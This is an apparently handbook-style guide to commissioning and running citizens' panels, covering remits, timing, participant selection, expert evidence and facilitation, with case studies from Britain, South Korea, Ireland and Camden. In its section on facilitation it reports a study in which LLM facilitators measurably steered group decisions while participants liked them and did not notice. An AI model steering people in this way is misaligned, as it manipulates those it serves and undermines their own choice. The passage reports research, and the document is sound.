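No public body had agreed to do anything with the reports. The law behind the US nanotechnology programme encouraged public input but did not oblige any agency to use the reports. Recruiters had nevertheless told applicants that the aim was to produce recommendations for policy makers, according to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a book chapter on the event. The forum had no formal or direct link to those policy makers' decisions, although Participedia says the organisers presented the final report to a group of them.

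By the end, participants felt more competent to discuss such issues but had less faith that their opinions or actions could affect political outcomes. In their summary, Hamlett and colleagues mention only that feelings of efficacy increased. Participants may have lost faith because there was no body to receive their advice, but so might anyone who had spent a month reading about technologies that seemed to be developing faster than regulators could respond. The study had no comparison group to help separate these explanations.

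The recipient alone does not explain the difference between Denmark and the United States. Denmark is small, its Board held conferences regularly, and the Board's influence on policy is uncertain. The contrast in what happened to the panels' views is better supported. In 1987 a member of the Danish Parliament used a conference, soon after it ended, in a debate on the programme it related to. Ten years later the Boston panel's views reached two congressional offices and the Vice President's, but Guston found no sign that they had affected a decision.

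### Questions to ask before starting

Few recipients will promise to adopt advice they have not seen. Europäische Akademie (2004), in a European project on technology assessment, found that a customer usually orders a study to inform a concrete decision but makes no advance commitment to its results. A refusal to promise adoption is therefore normal. An organiser can still find out a good deal by asking a possible recipient these questions:

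- Which decision are you going to make, and what about it is still open? An official who can only name a subject, such as "the future of telecommunications", has not yet offered the panel anything to advise on.
- Is the decision yours? Scotland's climate assembly made many recommendations that its government lacked the full power to carry out, and it would have been better to establish the limits before the members met.
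- Who will read the report, and what can that person do with it? A liaison officer can pass it on, but someone who drafts rules or sits on the relevant committee can use it.
- Will that person help to shape the question and be available while the panel is working? This is the direct cooperation that the Danish Board sought with its most important audiences.
- Who else has to agree, and would your successor still want the advice? An organiser who hears that only one minister or party supports the panel should talk to the others too.
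- What could the panel recommend that you would find unwelcome, and may it publish that anyway?

The answers should be in writing, because the person who gives them may have left the job by the time the panel reports. Gore's office was harder to reach in 1997 partly because his staff had changed.

Some bodies want to be seen consulting the public more than they want advice. One sign is that they are keen to announce a panel before they can name a decision it would inform. Another is that the press office leads the discussions and policy staff never take part. A body that has already made its decision may want a panel to reassure people about it.

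Seeking media appeal is a weaker sign that a body mainly wants publicity, because sincere organisers seek it too, as those in Boston did. A more reliable test is to ask for something that requires effort from the body, such as a place on a committee's agenda a month after the panel ends, or a few days of a senior official's time. A body that mainly wants publicity will probably offer a minister to open the first session but won't assign anyone to read the report.

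If no suitable body agrees, the organiser can wait, choose a narrower question that an agency needs answered, or run the panel openly as research or public education. In that last case, the invitation letter should make clear that no policy maker has asked for the results.

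## Setting the question and the date

Once a recipient has named a decision, the organisers have to turn it into a remit and agree when the answer is due. The question can be closed, giving members a fixed set of options, often only two, or open, giving them a subject and letting them decide what matters about it.

The question in Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops was about as open as such an exercise allows. Participants in South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll considered only whether to finish or abandon two nuclear reactors. The Korean president announced that construction would resume two days after the panel's result came out. The British government made its decision more than five months after the debate's report, and independent evaluators found no clear sign that the debate had influenced the policy that followed. The breadth of the question explains only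 part of this contrast, because the two exercises also differed in who took part, what the government had promised and how well the timing suited the decision.

### GM Nation?

In 1998 the British government began farm-scale trials of GM crops that tolerate weedkiller, to find out how growing them would affect wildlife. Campaigners tried to destroy the crops. In 2001 an advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, called for a public debate on whether farmers should grow the trial crops commercially and on "broader questions". Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, agreed in July 2002 and added a parallel review of the science and study of the economics.

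The debate's official evaluators describe what followed. According to Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, an independent steering board with members from all sides of the dispute oversaw the debate, and its aims included the sentence "The public will frame the issues for debate." In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people to learn how the public would approach the subject. The main debate, GM Nation?, ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003 and had three main parts:

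- Open meetings, which anyone could attend. Six large ones drew about 1,000 people, councils and other big organisations hosted about 40 more, and local groups held over 600. The steering board estimated total attendance at 20,000, though Coghlan, in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, gives a figure of at least 8,000.
- A website with information and a questionnaire, which organisers also handed out on paper. It had 13 standard questions about attitudes to GM, and 36,553 people or groups sent in responses.
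- Ten selected discussion groups, with 77 members in all, whom recruiters chose to reflect the population. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members kept diaries of what they read and whom they talked to in between.

Only the discussion groups resembled a panel. The organisers used them as a check on the open meetings, whose participants had selected themselves. Nobody in any part of the debate had to reach a decision.

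The steering board published its report on 24 September 2003. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* lists its main conclusions: people felt uneasy about GM, saw little case for early commercialisation, mistrusted both the government and multinational companies, and wanted more research. The board also concluded that attitudes hardened as people engaged more with the issue. However, the organisers surveyed only the 77 discussion-group participants twice, so there is little direct evidence that anyone changed their mind.

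### What the evaluators found

Participants mostly enjoyed the workshops and the large meetings and considered them fair. But when the evaluators asked a representative sample of the public the debate's own attitude questions, they found that participants were more negative about GM food than the country as a whole. Their February 2004 report concluded that the debate had overstated the strength of anti-GM feeling in Britain, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004).

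According to Açık Radyo's *GM crops?*, a biotechnology industry group claimed that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the response forms, a charge that the debate's chairman, Malcolm Grant, rejected. A debate that anyone can join is open to this charge, whether or not it is true, and a minister who dislikes the result can use it.

The evaluators also criticised the unclear aims. They received the steering board's final list of objectives only after the first workshop, and they thought most of the objectives too vague to measure. One was to run an "innovative" debate. Another test of success was whether the final report could reasonably be said to have had some impact on government, but this was harder to judge because the board had not said what sort of impact it wanted.

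The GM debate seems to have come too late in the political argument, but too early for participants to discuss the evidence the government was waiting for. People who went to a meeting in June had neither of the ministerial reports on GM that Açık Radyo mentions, apparently the science and economic reviews, because these came out in July. The results of the farm-scale trials, which had prompted the debate, appeared on 16 October, according to Greenpeace's *The politics of GM in the UK*. The Open University describes the debate as very rushed and too late in the day, which also seems fair, since the argument had been going on for years and a decision was due soon.

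In March 2004 Beckett told the House of Commons that the government would judge GM crops case by case. The government agreed in principle to the commercial growing of one herbicide-tolerant maize, subject to conditions, and opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape in the way the trials had tested. These choices followed the trial results, which were worse for wildlife in beet and rape than in maize. Rowe and colleagues considered the debate's influence minor.

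The government had pledged to take lay views into account along with expert advice (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006, *On evaluating the GM Nation?*). It would be hard to show that it broke this pledge. The closest thing to advice in the steering board's conclusions was "little support for early commercialisation", which did not specify which crops to hold back, for how long, or what evidence would be enough to release them. Ministers had to decide about maize, beet and rape, but nobody had asked the public about each crop separately.

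### Shin-Gori 5 and 6

Moon Jae-in won South Korea's presidential election in May 2017 after promising to scrap Shin-Gori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction near Ulsan. The project was almost 30% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). On 27 June the government decided to stop construction and hold a deliberative poll on whether to finish the reactors. The halt lasted three months, and the state-run builder expected it to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

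Moon said he would follow the outcome "no matter what" (Jung, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*), which may have helped the panel work well. In *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation*, Shin and Lee (2021) compare two Korean deliberations on nuclear energy and argue that participation is more effective when the outcome looks likely to be accepted.

A nine-member committee led by a former Supreme Court judge ran the process, and campaigners and the nuclear industry could not sit on it. The committee first surveyed about 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were interested in taking part. According to Participedia, it then drew 500 of them by lot, balanced by gender, age and existing opinion of the reactors. On 16 September, 478 came to the orientation day, and 471 stayed until the vote.

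Each member received a 70-page briefing book. The committee wrote the first two chapters, on the process and on nuclear power, and each side wrote one of the other two. Half of the copies had the two sides' chapters in reverse order. Experts checked the numerical claims, but nobody reviewed the other arguments. Members could also watch 11 video lectures and send questions to experts from both sides.

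They then met for four sessions from 13 to 15 October. The first three covered the general case for each option, safety and the environment, and the economy, and the fourth was a final round. In each session, both sides gave presentations, members talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and each group asked each side one question.

Choi, in *Innovations in Managing Intractable Public Conflicts*, gives the results of successive surveys:

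| Survey | Resume | Stop | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, about 20,000 people | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Second, panel members | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Fourth, after the forum | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Final choice between the two | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

(Choi's table prints 35.4% for "stop" in the fourth survey, but the changes listed beside it give 39.4%.)

Support for resuming rose by almost 15 points between the second survey and the final choice, apparently because undecided members took sides in about the same proportion as everyone else. Among members who already had an opinion in the second survey, 59% favoured resuming, nearly the same as the final share. Members may also have switched sides in opposite directions, which would not show in these totals. Most of the undecided made up their minds at the forum. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory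 Surveys for Public Deliberation*, count about 130 undecided members before it and about 13 after.

So a simple poll that ignored the "don't knows" might well have given the same answer. But it probably would not have settled the dispute as effectively, because many environmental groups that wanted the reactors cancelled said they respected the committee's result. The committee reported on 20 October, and Moon announced the restart on 22 October.

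The final survey also asked about nuclear power in general, and 53.2% of members wanted South Korea to reduce it, 35.5% to maintain it and 9.7% to expand it. Moon took this as support for his phase-out and said the country would build no more new reactors. But according to the World Nuclear Association's *South Korea*, work on two more, Shin Hanul 3 and 4, began in May 2025 and May 2026. Shin-Gori 5, now called Saeul 3, started up in April 2026, and its twin is waiting for an operating licence. The panel's answer about two named reactors led directly to an order to resume work, while later governments could drop the preference it expressed on energy policy.

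### Criticisms of the Korean process

Members had about a month to study the subject and only four hours of small-group discussion. Many complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people, especially as the groups spent part of it wording their questions. One proposal was to bring members together twice for several days, but The Dissolve's *Nuclear Twins Born Out of a Wrong Question* quotes an official as saying that the ten-day Chuseok holiday ruled this out. More time would also have cost about 33 billion won for each extra month of halted construction, by the builder's estimate.

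Local residents had a weak voice. Almost 4 million people lived within 30 kilometres of the plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017), but a national lottery gave them no more seats than their share of the population. Hwang's *Singori Nuclear Reactors 5 and 6's Public Consultation and the Tasks Ahead* (2018) makes the same criticism in an account of a talk by Lee Heon-seok, who had campaigned against the reactors, and adds that future generations, who will inherit the waste, had no voice either. Extra seats for neighbours would not obviously have favoured either side, because some feared an accident while others expected jobs and payments from the project.

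Some evidence also suggests that the last presentation influenced members, though it does not concern the vote. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, studied what members wrote when the final survey asked what the government should do after either outcome. Local people, companies and land came up 189 times. This surprised Kim and Yim, both nuclear engineers, because the briefing material had hardly mentioned compensation or relocation. They found only about five seconds on the subject, in one video lecture. But shortly before the survey, a speaker for the anti-reactor side had described residents near another plant who had camped in protest for years, asking the government to move them. Kim and Yim concluded that members had given too much weight to what they heard last.

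This is possible, but their figures suggest another explanation. Of the 90 requests to compensate residents, 71 were about what should happen if the government cancelled the reactors. Members may have been thinking of the jobs and money the area would lose, which the speaker did not discuss. Even if the speech affected the main vote, the speaker's side still lost by 19 points.

The Dissolve, written by a journalist who supported the phase-out, objects to the question itself. By the time the panel met, 1.6 trillion won had gone into the project, and the industry kept reminding members of it. Money that nobody can recover is a poor reason to continue. A sounder reason is that finishing a reactor that is 30% complete costs less than building a new one. The Dissolve also cites a Seoul professor's worry that putting the two survey questions side by side encouraged members to compromise by giving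 the reactors to one side and the long-term policy to the other.

Critics on the other side complained that stopping construction before the panel met pressured members to vote against the reactors. The government could hardly have avoided both objections, because each additional week of construction would have strengthened the case for finishing.

### Closed and open questions

The government could act on the answer to the Korean question at once because it could order either option. But the government alone chose the options, and members could not vote to finish one reactor and cancel the other, or to wait for more evidence. According to The Diplomat, it had emerged after a 2016 earthquake in the region that no one had properly investigated the site's geology before the government licensed construction. A member who wanted a geological survey before deciding still had to vote for one of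 the two options.

A closed question also leaves out whatever the commissioner has not thought of. The Korean survey offered eight follow-up measures, seven on nuclear power and one on renewable energy. None concerned the people who lived nearby. Their situation came up only because the committee had left a blank space for comments, which took almost no effort to include.

The British debate was much better at finding neglected issues. It showed ministers how little people trusted them or the companies that sold GM seed, which the science and economic reviews were unlikely to do. But distrust is difficult to act on, and no one asked participants what would reduce it. The 1997 panel in Boston had similar trouble after its organisers borrowed the Danish practice of letting members set the questions.

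Many good remits lie between the two. In 2021 a Brussels committee of citizens and members of parliament considered how to introduce 5G. That question leaves more room than a vote on whether to have 5G and less than a debate about telecommunications. Organisers can also put a closed question first and an open one after it. A hypothetical remit for Britain in 2003 might have read: "For each crop in the farm-scale trials, should the government allow commercial growing? What trial result or safeguard would change your answer? What else should ministers deal with before they decide?" The answers to the first question would have shown Beckett what an informed group thought about maize, and the last question would still have let the group's members raise trust.

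A closed question assumes that the commissioner knows which decision is coming. If the subject is too new for officials to have identified the choices, a closed question will only reflect their guesses, and asking panel members which problems need attention first is probably better. The commissioner should then expect a list of priorities, say so publicly, and not criticise the panel later for being vague.

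### A remit in two steps

Six committees of the House of Commons asked the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK, which met from January to May 2020, how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. This question set the goal but left the means wide open. The committees also supplied a list of topics, with some marked as less important in case time ran out.

For *The Scope of Climate Assemblies*, Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2021) surveyed the assembly members, interviewed 28 of them along with members of parliament and officials, and observed the meetings. The organisers had tried to fit the subject into the available time by dividing the assembly members into three groups, on travel, the home, and consumption and land use. Each group studied its own topic and received only short summaries of the others.

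This meant that some recommendations were voted on by only one group, and a civil servant who briefed ministers found it hard to persuade them to take a vote of 36 or 37 people seriously. It also made the advice less coherent, because the group on travel did not know what the group on consumption was deciding. The assembly produced 50 recommendations.

Members felt the loss of control as well. After the first weekend, when everyone had worked together on general principles, 77% said they had influenced the decisions quite a lot or very much. After the third weekend, when they voted in their groups, the figure was 29%. The researchers attribute much of this drop to the split. But the figure recovered only to 33% in the later online sessions, when all members again heard the same presentations, so something else must have contributed. One likely cause is that experts had written the "future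 scenarios" that members voted on in the third weekend. One member refused to take part in the first of those votes, saying "I didn't own what was being asked of me."

Elstub and colleagues propose setting the remit in two steps. The commissioner chooses the broad subject, so that the advice concerns something it is willing to act on. Members then spend a first weekend learning and decide which parts of the subject to take on in the time they have. Everyone studies the same, shorter list. If members still prefer to split into groups, the decision is at least their own. Policy makers also learn which issues an informed group considers most important.

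The researchers acknowledge that members may choose topics that don't interest the commissioner, fail to narrow the subject, or spend too much time arguing over the agenda. Ireland's assemblies used a small group of members to advise on the programme, which is faster but gives those members more influence than the rest. The proposal comes from a single exploratory case, and Climate Assembly UK did not try it. But its members suggested discussing the recovery from COVID-19, and the organisers added it to the programme.

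More time and money would also have helped, but perhaps less than you might expect. The French climate convention had ten weekends and a budget of €5.4 million, compared with six weekends and £560,000 in Britain, but it still divided its members into groups.

GM Nation? completed about half of this process. Its early workshops let ordinary people raise the issues that mattered to them, but the organisers then took all of those issues to the country without narrowing them. A commissioner that uses two steps can reduce the risk of drift by giving members, before they choose, a list of the decisions it expects to make in the next year or two, with dates. Members could still pick something else, but they would know that the commissioner did not expect to make a decision on it in that period.

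### Choosing the date

A panel has to report after the main evidence is available and before the decision becomes expensive to reverse. Sometimes there is no such period. In Britain the steering board reported three weeks before the trial results came out. In South Korea the evidence was plentiful, but construction was well under way. A panel that met before the regulator licensed the reactors in June 2016 could have considered whether the country needed them without also having to consider what to do with unfinished ones.

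If the evidence will arrive late, members can give a conditional answer, such as approving a crop only if the trials show no harm to particular kinds of wildlife. This advice stays useful when the results come in, and another advantage is that members state their standard before they know which side it will help. The organisers can also bring the same people back for a day once the results are out, if they have budgeted for it and told members in advance.

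If the decision is due too soon, the recipient can delay it, as Moon did. The delay is a strong sign of commitment, but it gives everyone a reason to hurry, so the panel's timetable may depend on the cost of the delay rather than on how long people need to learn the subject.

### A short test for a remit

An organiser can try out a draft remit with the recipient before inviting anyone:

- Write down two different answers that the panel might plausibly give, and ask the recipient what it would do after each. If it would do the same thing, the question is too vague or the decision has already been made.
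- Ask a critic from each side which option is missing. Then either add the option or explain in the briefing book why members cannot choose it.
- Check that members can reject every option, attach conditions and raise a problem that the remit does not mention.
- Divide the hours of meetings by the number of topics. If members would have to vote on something that they have not studied, cut topics or let the members cut them.
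- Mark on a calendar when the important evidence is due, when the panel reports, when the recipient decides, and when changing course becomes expensive. If these are in the wrong order, move the panel or ask for conditional advice.

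## Choosing participants, presenting evidence and facilitating

After setting the question and the date, organisers decide who will sit on the panel, what the members will hear and how the discussions will run. These choices limit how specific the answer can be. If nobody on the panel raises an objection, the recipient may later use it to reject the recommendations. Members who never learn what an option costs or what the law already requires can say little beyond what they would like to happen. A facilitator can also lead a divided group to agree on wording that everyone accepts only because it commits nobody to anything.

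### How many members, and which ones

One reason to choose a larger panel is that it is more likely to include people with minority views. Suppose 10% of people hold some view, for instance that hospitals should never use AI to read scans. If organisers draw members purely at random, each member has a 0.9 chance of not holding it, so the chance that nobody on a panel of n people holds it is 0.9ⁿ.

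| Panel size | Chance that no member holds the view | Chance that at most one does |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28% | 66% |
| 16 (average consensus conference) | 19% | 51% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 90 (average citizens' assembly) | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |

The last column matters because a lone dissenter may keep quiet. Much of the discussion also happens at small tables, and even on a panel of 40, a table of eight has a 43% chance of including nobody with the view. Organisers can move people between tables, and Kyi and colleagues describe seating plans that spread attitudes and backgrounds around the room.

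Organisers usually choose participants by stratified selection rather than a simple draw. They divide the population into groups by a trait such as age, use the census to work out how many seats each group should have, and draw lots within each group. If a quarter of adults are over 60, a panel of 40 reserves ten seats for them, whereas a simple draw might pick only six. Combining several traits soon produces more groups than there are seats. Two genders, five age bands, four levels of schooling and five regions make 200 groups. Organisers therefore set targets for each trait separately, and can use software to search for a panel that meets them all.

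Stratifying guarantees a mix of traits but not of opinions. It improves the odds in the table only if the view is more common in some groups than in others. Organisers can also balance a panel by opinion, as the South Korean committee did, but this works less well for a new technology that most people have no opinion about yet.

Quotas can't fully correct for who volunteers, or for who stays. In 2025 and 2026 the London borough of Camden ran a panel on adult social care, the support councils arrange for adults who need help because of age, illness or disability. It was the first test of Waves, a model that the think tank Demos and its partners designed to involve more people through software. According to Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026), more than 1,200 residents answered an online question, and nearly 800 of them were interested in doing more. Women made up 67% of those who answered.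 A stratified draw can fix that imbalance, but it can't add people who were unwilling to fill in a council survey online.

Camden selected 50 people by lot, of whom 41 came and 30 returned for the last sessions about three months later. The shares of Black and Asian members fell slightly, and the share of homeowners rose. If 10% of people hold a view, the chance that no member holds it rises from 0.5% with 50 members to about 4% with 30. The council decided against adding new members because the newcomers would have missed the earlier learning. An organiser who wants 40 people at the end, and expects losses like Camden's, would need to select about 67.

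For most technology questions, a panel of about 40 people seems sensible. It is unlikely to miss a fairly common view, and everyone can still hear the same evidence and vote on every recommendation, which the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK could not do. No affordable panel will include every small group, though. Even a panel of 90 has a 16% chance of missing a view that 2% of people hold. If a decision would heavily affect a few people, such as those who lived near the Korean reactors, calling some of them as witnesses is safer than relying on the lottery to pick them.

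### Who chooses the experts

The lay members of a Danish consensus conference chose their experts from a list that somebody else had written. According to Blok, the organisers appointed a planning committee of six to eight professionals from different fields, who approved the briefing material and suggested the speakers. In Ireland, a steering group made up of the chair and some elected members shaped the choice of speakers for the citizens' assembly on climate change. In Camden, a board of national experts and council leaders, chaired by the councillor responsible for social care, reviewed the content of the sessions. Giving the recipient of the recommendations such a role helps keep the evidence relevant to it, but also lets it influence what members hear.

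Blok studied a Danish conference held in May 2003 on environmental economics, which includes putting a money value on nature so that officials can weigh costs against benefits. The subject was already political. The government had promised "more environment for money" and had set up an institute to do such analyses, led by Bjørn Lomborg, a controversial statistician. The 19 experts included nine economists, several natural and political scientists, a conservationist and an environmental sociologist. None came from ecological economics, a rival school with several Danish practitioners.

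The briefing's opening paragraphs assumed that environmental economics would become more influential. Blok thinks this helps explain why the members' verdict was "yes, but". They accepted the method as a practical tool, provided that analysts stated uncertainties publicly, researchers from other disciplines helped design and check the studies, and politicians took responsibility for the ethical choices.

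One exchange shows how open disagreement can help a panel be specific. Economists use a discount rate to give future costs and benefits less weight. The sociologist proposed a rate of zero, which would count a benefit in 50 years as fully as one today. The economists had to respond, and their answers revealed how much they disagreed with each other. The panel members reported this disagreement and wanted economists to agree on a common approach, so that nobody could manipulate an analysis by choosing a convenient rate. If each economist had given a separate talk on methods, the members might never have learned that the rate was in dispute.

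The programme mostly sent technical questions to economists and ethical ones to other speakers. This made the economists' value judgements look like technical matters. In Blok's view, the most effective critics were the sociologist and a natural scientist, who understood the calculations well enough to point out the values in them. Organisers can look for critics like these. They can also put the same question to several experts at once and ask each what evidence would change their mind.

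### How far speakers sway a panel

Some of the sociologist's points reappeared almost word for word in the members' statement. Blok had no access to their private discussions, so it is unclear whether the sociologist changed their minds or helped them express what they already thought.

In *Climate change communication and public engagement in interpersonal deliberative settings*, Muradova, Walker and Colli (2020) looked for similar influence in Ireland. In autumn 2017 the 99 members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly heard 21 speakers on climate change, 15 experts and six witnesses with a personal story. The researchers watched recordings of the talks and scored how well each speaker communicated, including their use of real-life examples. They also counted each speaker's proposals and graded how closely each proposal matched an item on the assembly's final ballot. Then they looked for combinations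 of features that successful speakers shared.

Good communicators who made many proposals tended to get a high proportion of them onto the ballot. So did speakers who made only a few proposals, if other speakers repeated them. Experts and witnesses seemed to succeed in different ways. An expert on local councils made seven proposals, and five reached the ballot. One witness spoke only about food waste, which nobody else mentioned, and got two of four proposals onto the ballot.

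Muradova and colleagues' results do not clearly support their conclusion that good communication always matters. In one of their models, men whose proposals other speakers repeated did well whether or not they communicated effectively. The researchers also acknowledge that the most repeated ideas, such as wind energy and electric vehicles, may already have been prominent in Irish debate. With only 21 speakers, these patterns are suggestive at best.

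In a Finnish experiment in March 2021, 70 people met online for a weekend to discuss COVID-19 restrictions. Half questioned a lawyer and a sociologist on the first day and two health experts on the second, while the other half did so in reverse order. The group that began with the health experts moved towards stricter rules on one question, then moved back after hearing the other pair. According to *Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics*, Leino and colleagues (2022) found that neither the experts' field nor the order of the hearings affected how members' views developed. Groups of 35 are too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result eases the worry, raised after the Korean poll, that members give too much weight to whoever speaks last.

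The Irish and Finnish findings are compatible because the Finnish researchers measured members' opinions, while Muradova and colleagues traced proposals into a text. A speaker may barely change members' opinions and still supply the proposals that members adopt. Supplying proposals is probably the more important influence when a panel has to write specific advice, because members need a source for the specifics. One safeguard is to ask every speaker for written proposals, with the same limit on number and length, so that an idea can reach members even if the talk is poor.

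### Costs and existing law

Technical briefings explain how a technology works and what might go wrong, but they rarely tell members what the body receiving their recommendations already does, what else it could do, or what that would cost. In Camden, members heard about the pressures on social care and then proposed 142 actions, which staff condensed to 71 by removing duplicates. Nobody had yet checked which of these the council already carried out or which were feasible.

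The members then voted for their top ten suggestions, which are listed in Camden Council's report on the panel's findings, *We Care* (2026). They included "Employ more carers" and "Increase wages for paid care workers", with no sum or source of money. One member called the result "a wish list" and wondered how the wishes could come true. In a cabinet paper, also titled *We Care*, Camden Council reported that it was already doing most of what the members had suggested. It concluded that it should communicate better, which may be true, but the members could also have learned what the council was already doing from a two-page list before they began. The cabinet noted the findings in July 2026, according to Open Council Network. Anything that requires new commissioning will need its own business case.

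Members can avoid much of this if they have a page on each main option that sets out the current law and practice, who can change them, what the change would cost and who would pay. If the members in the earlier hospital example had known how much of radiologists' time full reporting would take, they could have asked for figures from a sample of scans instead. The recipient's officials are usually best placed to make such estimates, but they may overstate the cost of an option they dislike, so an outside critic should check the figures.

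Organisers can go further and give people a full menu of policy options. *Experts and expertise in practices of citizen engagement in climate policy* compares the Irish assembly with a Dutch exercise in which more than 10,000 people weighed climate policies online, using experts' information on the effects of each. In both countries, the way organisers arranged and presented expertise affected which options were open to participants. A costed menu makes trade-offs hard to ignore, but it favours the options that its writers thought of. If a panel meets over several weekends, members can add their own options and officials can cost them before the next session.

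### What a facilitator does

Facilitators have four main tasks, and the order matters. Imagine a table of eight discussing AI in hospitals.

1. Even out participation. The facilitator invites quiet members to speak, holds back those who talk a lot, and may ask everyone to write down a thought before anyone speaks.
2. Draw out reasons. If two members want a radiologist to check every scan, the facilitator asks why. One may fear missed cancers, while the other wants a person to blame when something goes wrong. The second concern might call for a rule on liability instead.
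3. Expose trade-offs. If radiologists check every scan, some patients may wait longer for a result. The facilitator asks who would wait and whether the members would still want the rule.
4. Narrow the options. The group merges ideas that overlap, sets aside any that the recipient cannot carry out, and decides which of the rest deserve the remaining time.

Camden moved to the last task too soon. Members ranked the 71 ideas in ten-minute discussions before they had properly examined the trade-offs, and the council later called the ranking premature.

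Camden's trial also gives some idea of what happens without a facilitator. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, a January 2026 reflection by one of the facilitators, describes small groups that largely ran themselves while software prompted anyone who had not spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first, though they improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of members agreed that they had opportunities to share their ideas, but one reported that two others "hardly said a word", apparently from nerves, and several found even 10 to 15 minutes too long. These problems are plausible, although a professional facilitator is not a neutral judge of whether facilitators are necessary.

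Facilitators may also affect what a group decides. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment with human and AI facilitators, gave neither any information about the options, so that they could only structure the discussion. A facilitator on a real panel has read the briefing pack and may know what the commissioner hopes to hear.

This influence is easier to measure with software than with people, because researchers can give many groups the same facilitator. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money among charities, most of them with a large language model (LLM) as facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, and participation remained as unequal as before. They did measurably steer the groups' decisions, yet participants preferred having them. Human facilitators may behave differently,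 but the finding is a reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys, since people can enjoy a discussion without noticing that someone is steering it. An observer who notes which ideas came from the facilitator would provide better evidence.

### Bland agreement and borrowed detail

Facilitators seeking agreement often remove whatever someone objects to. Suppose one member wants hospitals to publish their AI's errors every month, another prefers once a year, and a third would send the figures only to a regulator. The facilitator suggests "Hospitals should be open about how well their AI performs." This isn't improper, and a tired group may welcome wording that all three members can accept, but it doesn't specify who should publish what, or when.

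It is natural to assume that vague wording at least wins wider support. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, expected this too, and devised a way to test it. They ask a range of raters whether a policy permits each of several realistic cases. If x is the share who think it does, the ambiguity score for that case is 4x(1 − x). When all ten of ten raters agree, the score is 0. When nine agree it is 0.36, and when they split evenly it is 1. The policy's overall score is the average across the cases. (The full method also asks whether the policy prohibits each case and combines the two answers.)

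In two large public discussions, Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. The evidence is preliminary because the team simulated the raters with language models, which it had compared with human raters in only one policy area. The team also compared different statements, not sharper and vaguer versions of the same one. Still, a facilitator who makes a text vaguer to win over the last few objectors may lose precision without gaining support. It would be better to keep the three reporting rules as separate options and let the whole panel choose.

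The opposite mistake is to press too hard for detail. A facilitator who knows that a good recommendation names a recipient and a date may ask, "So the health ministry, by the end of 2028?" If members nod, the recommendation becomes easy to check, but the facilitator has chosen the date for them. This may become clear only when an official asks a member why they chose 2028. Members may feel as little ownership of the date as one member of Climate Assembly UK felt of the experts' scenarios.

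Open questions reduce the risk. By asking "When would it be too late?", a facilitator invites both a date and a reason. If the facilitator has to offer examples, it helps to offer several, including having no deadline. If members have no view on the date, they can ask the recipient to set one publicly. This request is less precise than a date of their own, but they can defend it.

### The Habermas Machine

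In 2024 a team mostly from Google DeepMind published experiments on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that writes statements on behalf of a group. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it worked.

Each member of a small group wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted candidate statements (for example, 32) meant to express common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's opinion. The software combined these predictions as if they were votes in a ranked-choice election. Members then ranked the leading candidates themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used these criticisms to draft new versions. Finally,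 members ranked the revised statements and chose between the best of them and the original winner. Each question took about 15 minutes.

More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The AI produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes, and groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight. The team repeated the experiment with a sample that reflected the UK population and again found that groups moved closer together on some topics.

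This was an achievement, and newer models would probably write better statements, but the task was much easier than a panel's. Participants did not have to consider costs or who would carry out a proposal, and the procedure did not have them talk to one another. The software also chose the statement that members were most likely to endorse, which is what a facilitator seeking agreement does by hand. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an objection from Volpe (2025) that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. The findings on ambiguity suggest that aiming for endorsement need not produce vague text, but Tessler and colleagues report no test of whether anyone could act on the statements.

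Other software describes disagreement instead of drafting text that avoids it. *Habermolt* (2026) mentions Pol.is, which has people vote on one another's short statements and groups those who vote alike. It also mentions work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents a range of opinions in proportion. These tools seem more useful midway through a panel's work, when members need to know which points divide them before they start drafting.

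### Tests since 2024

AI facilitation can help groups reach a correct answer when there is one, though questions of technology policy usually don't have one. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to select the best candidate. Without help, 15 of 46 groups (33%) chose correctly. With an AI facilitator, 26 of 46 did (57%), and the figure was the same whether the AI worked at the level of individual members or of the whole group.

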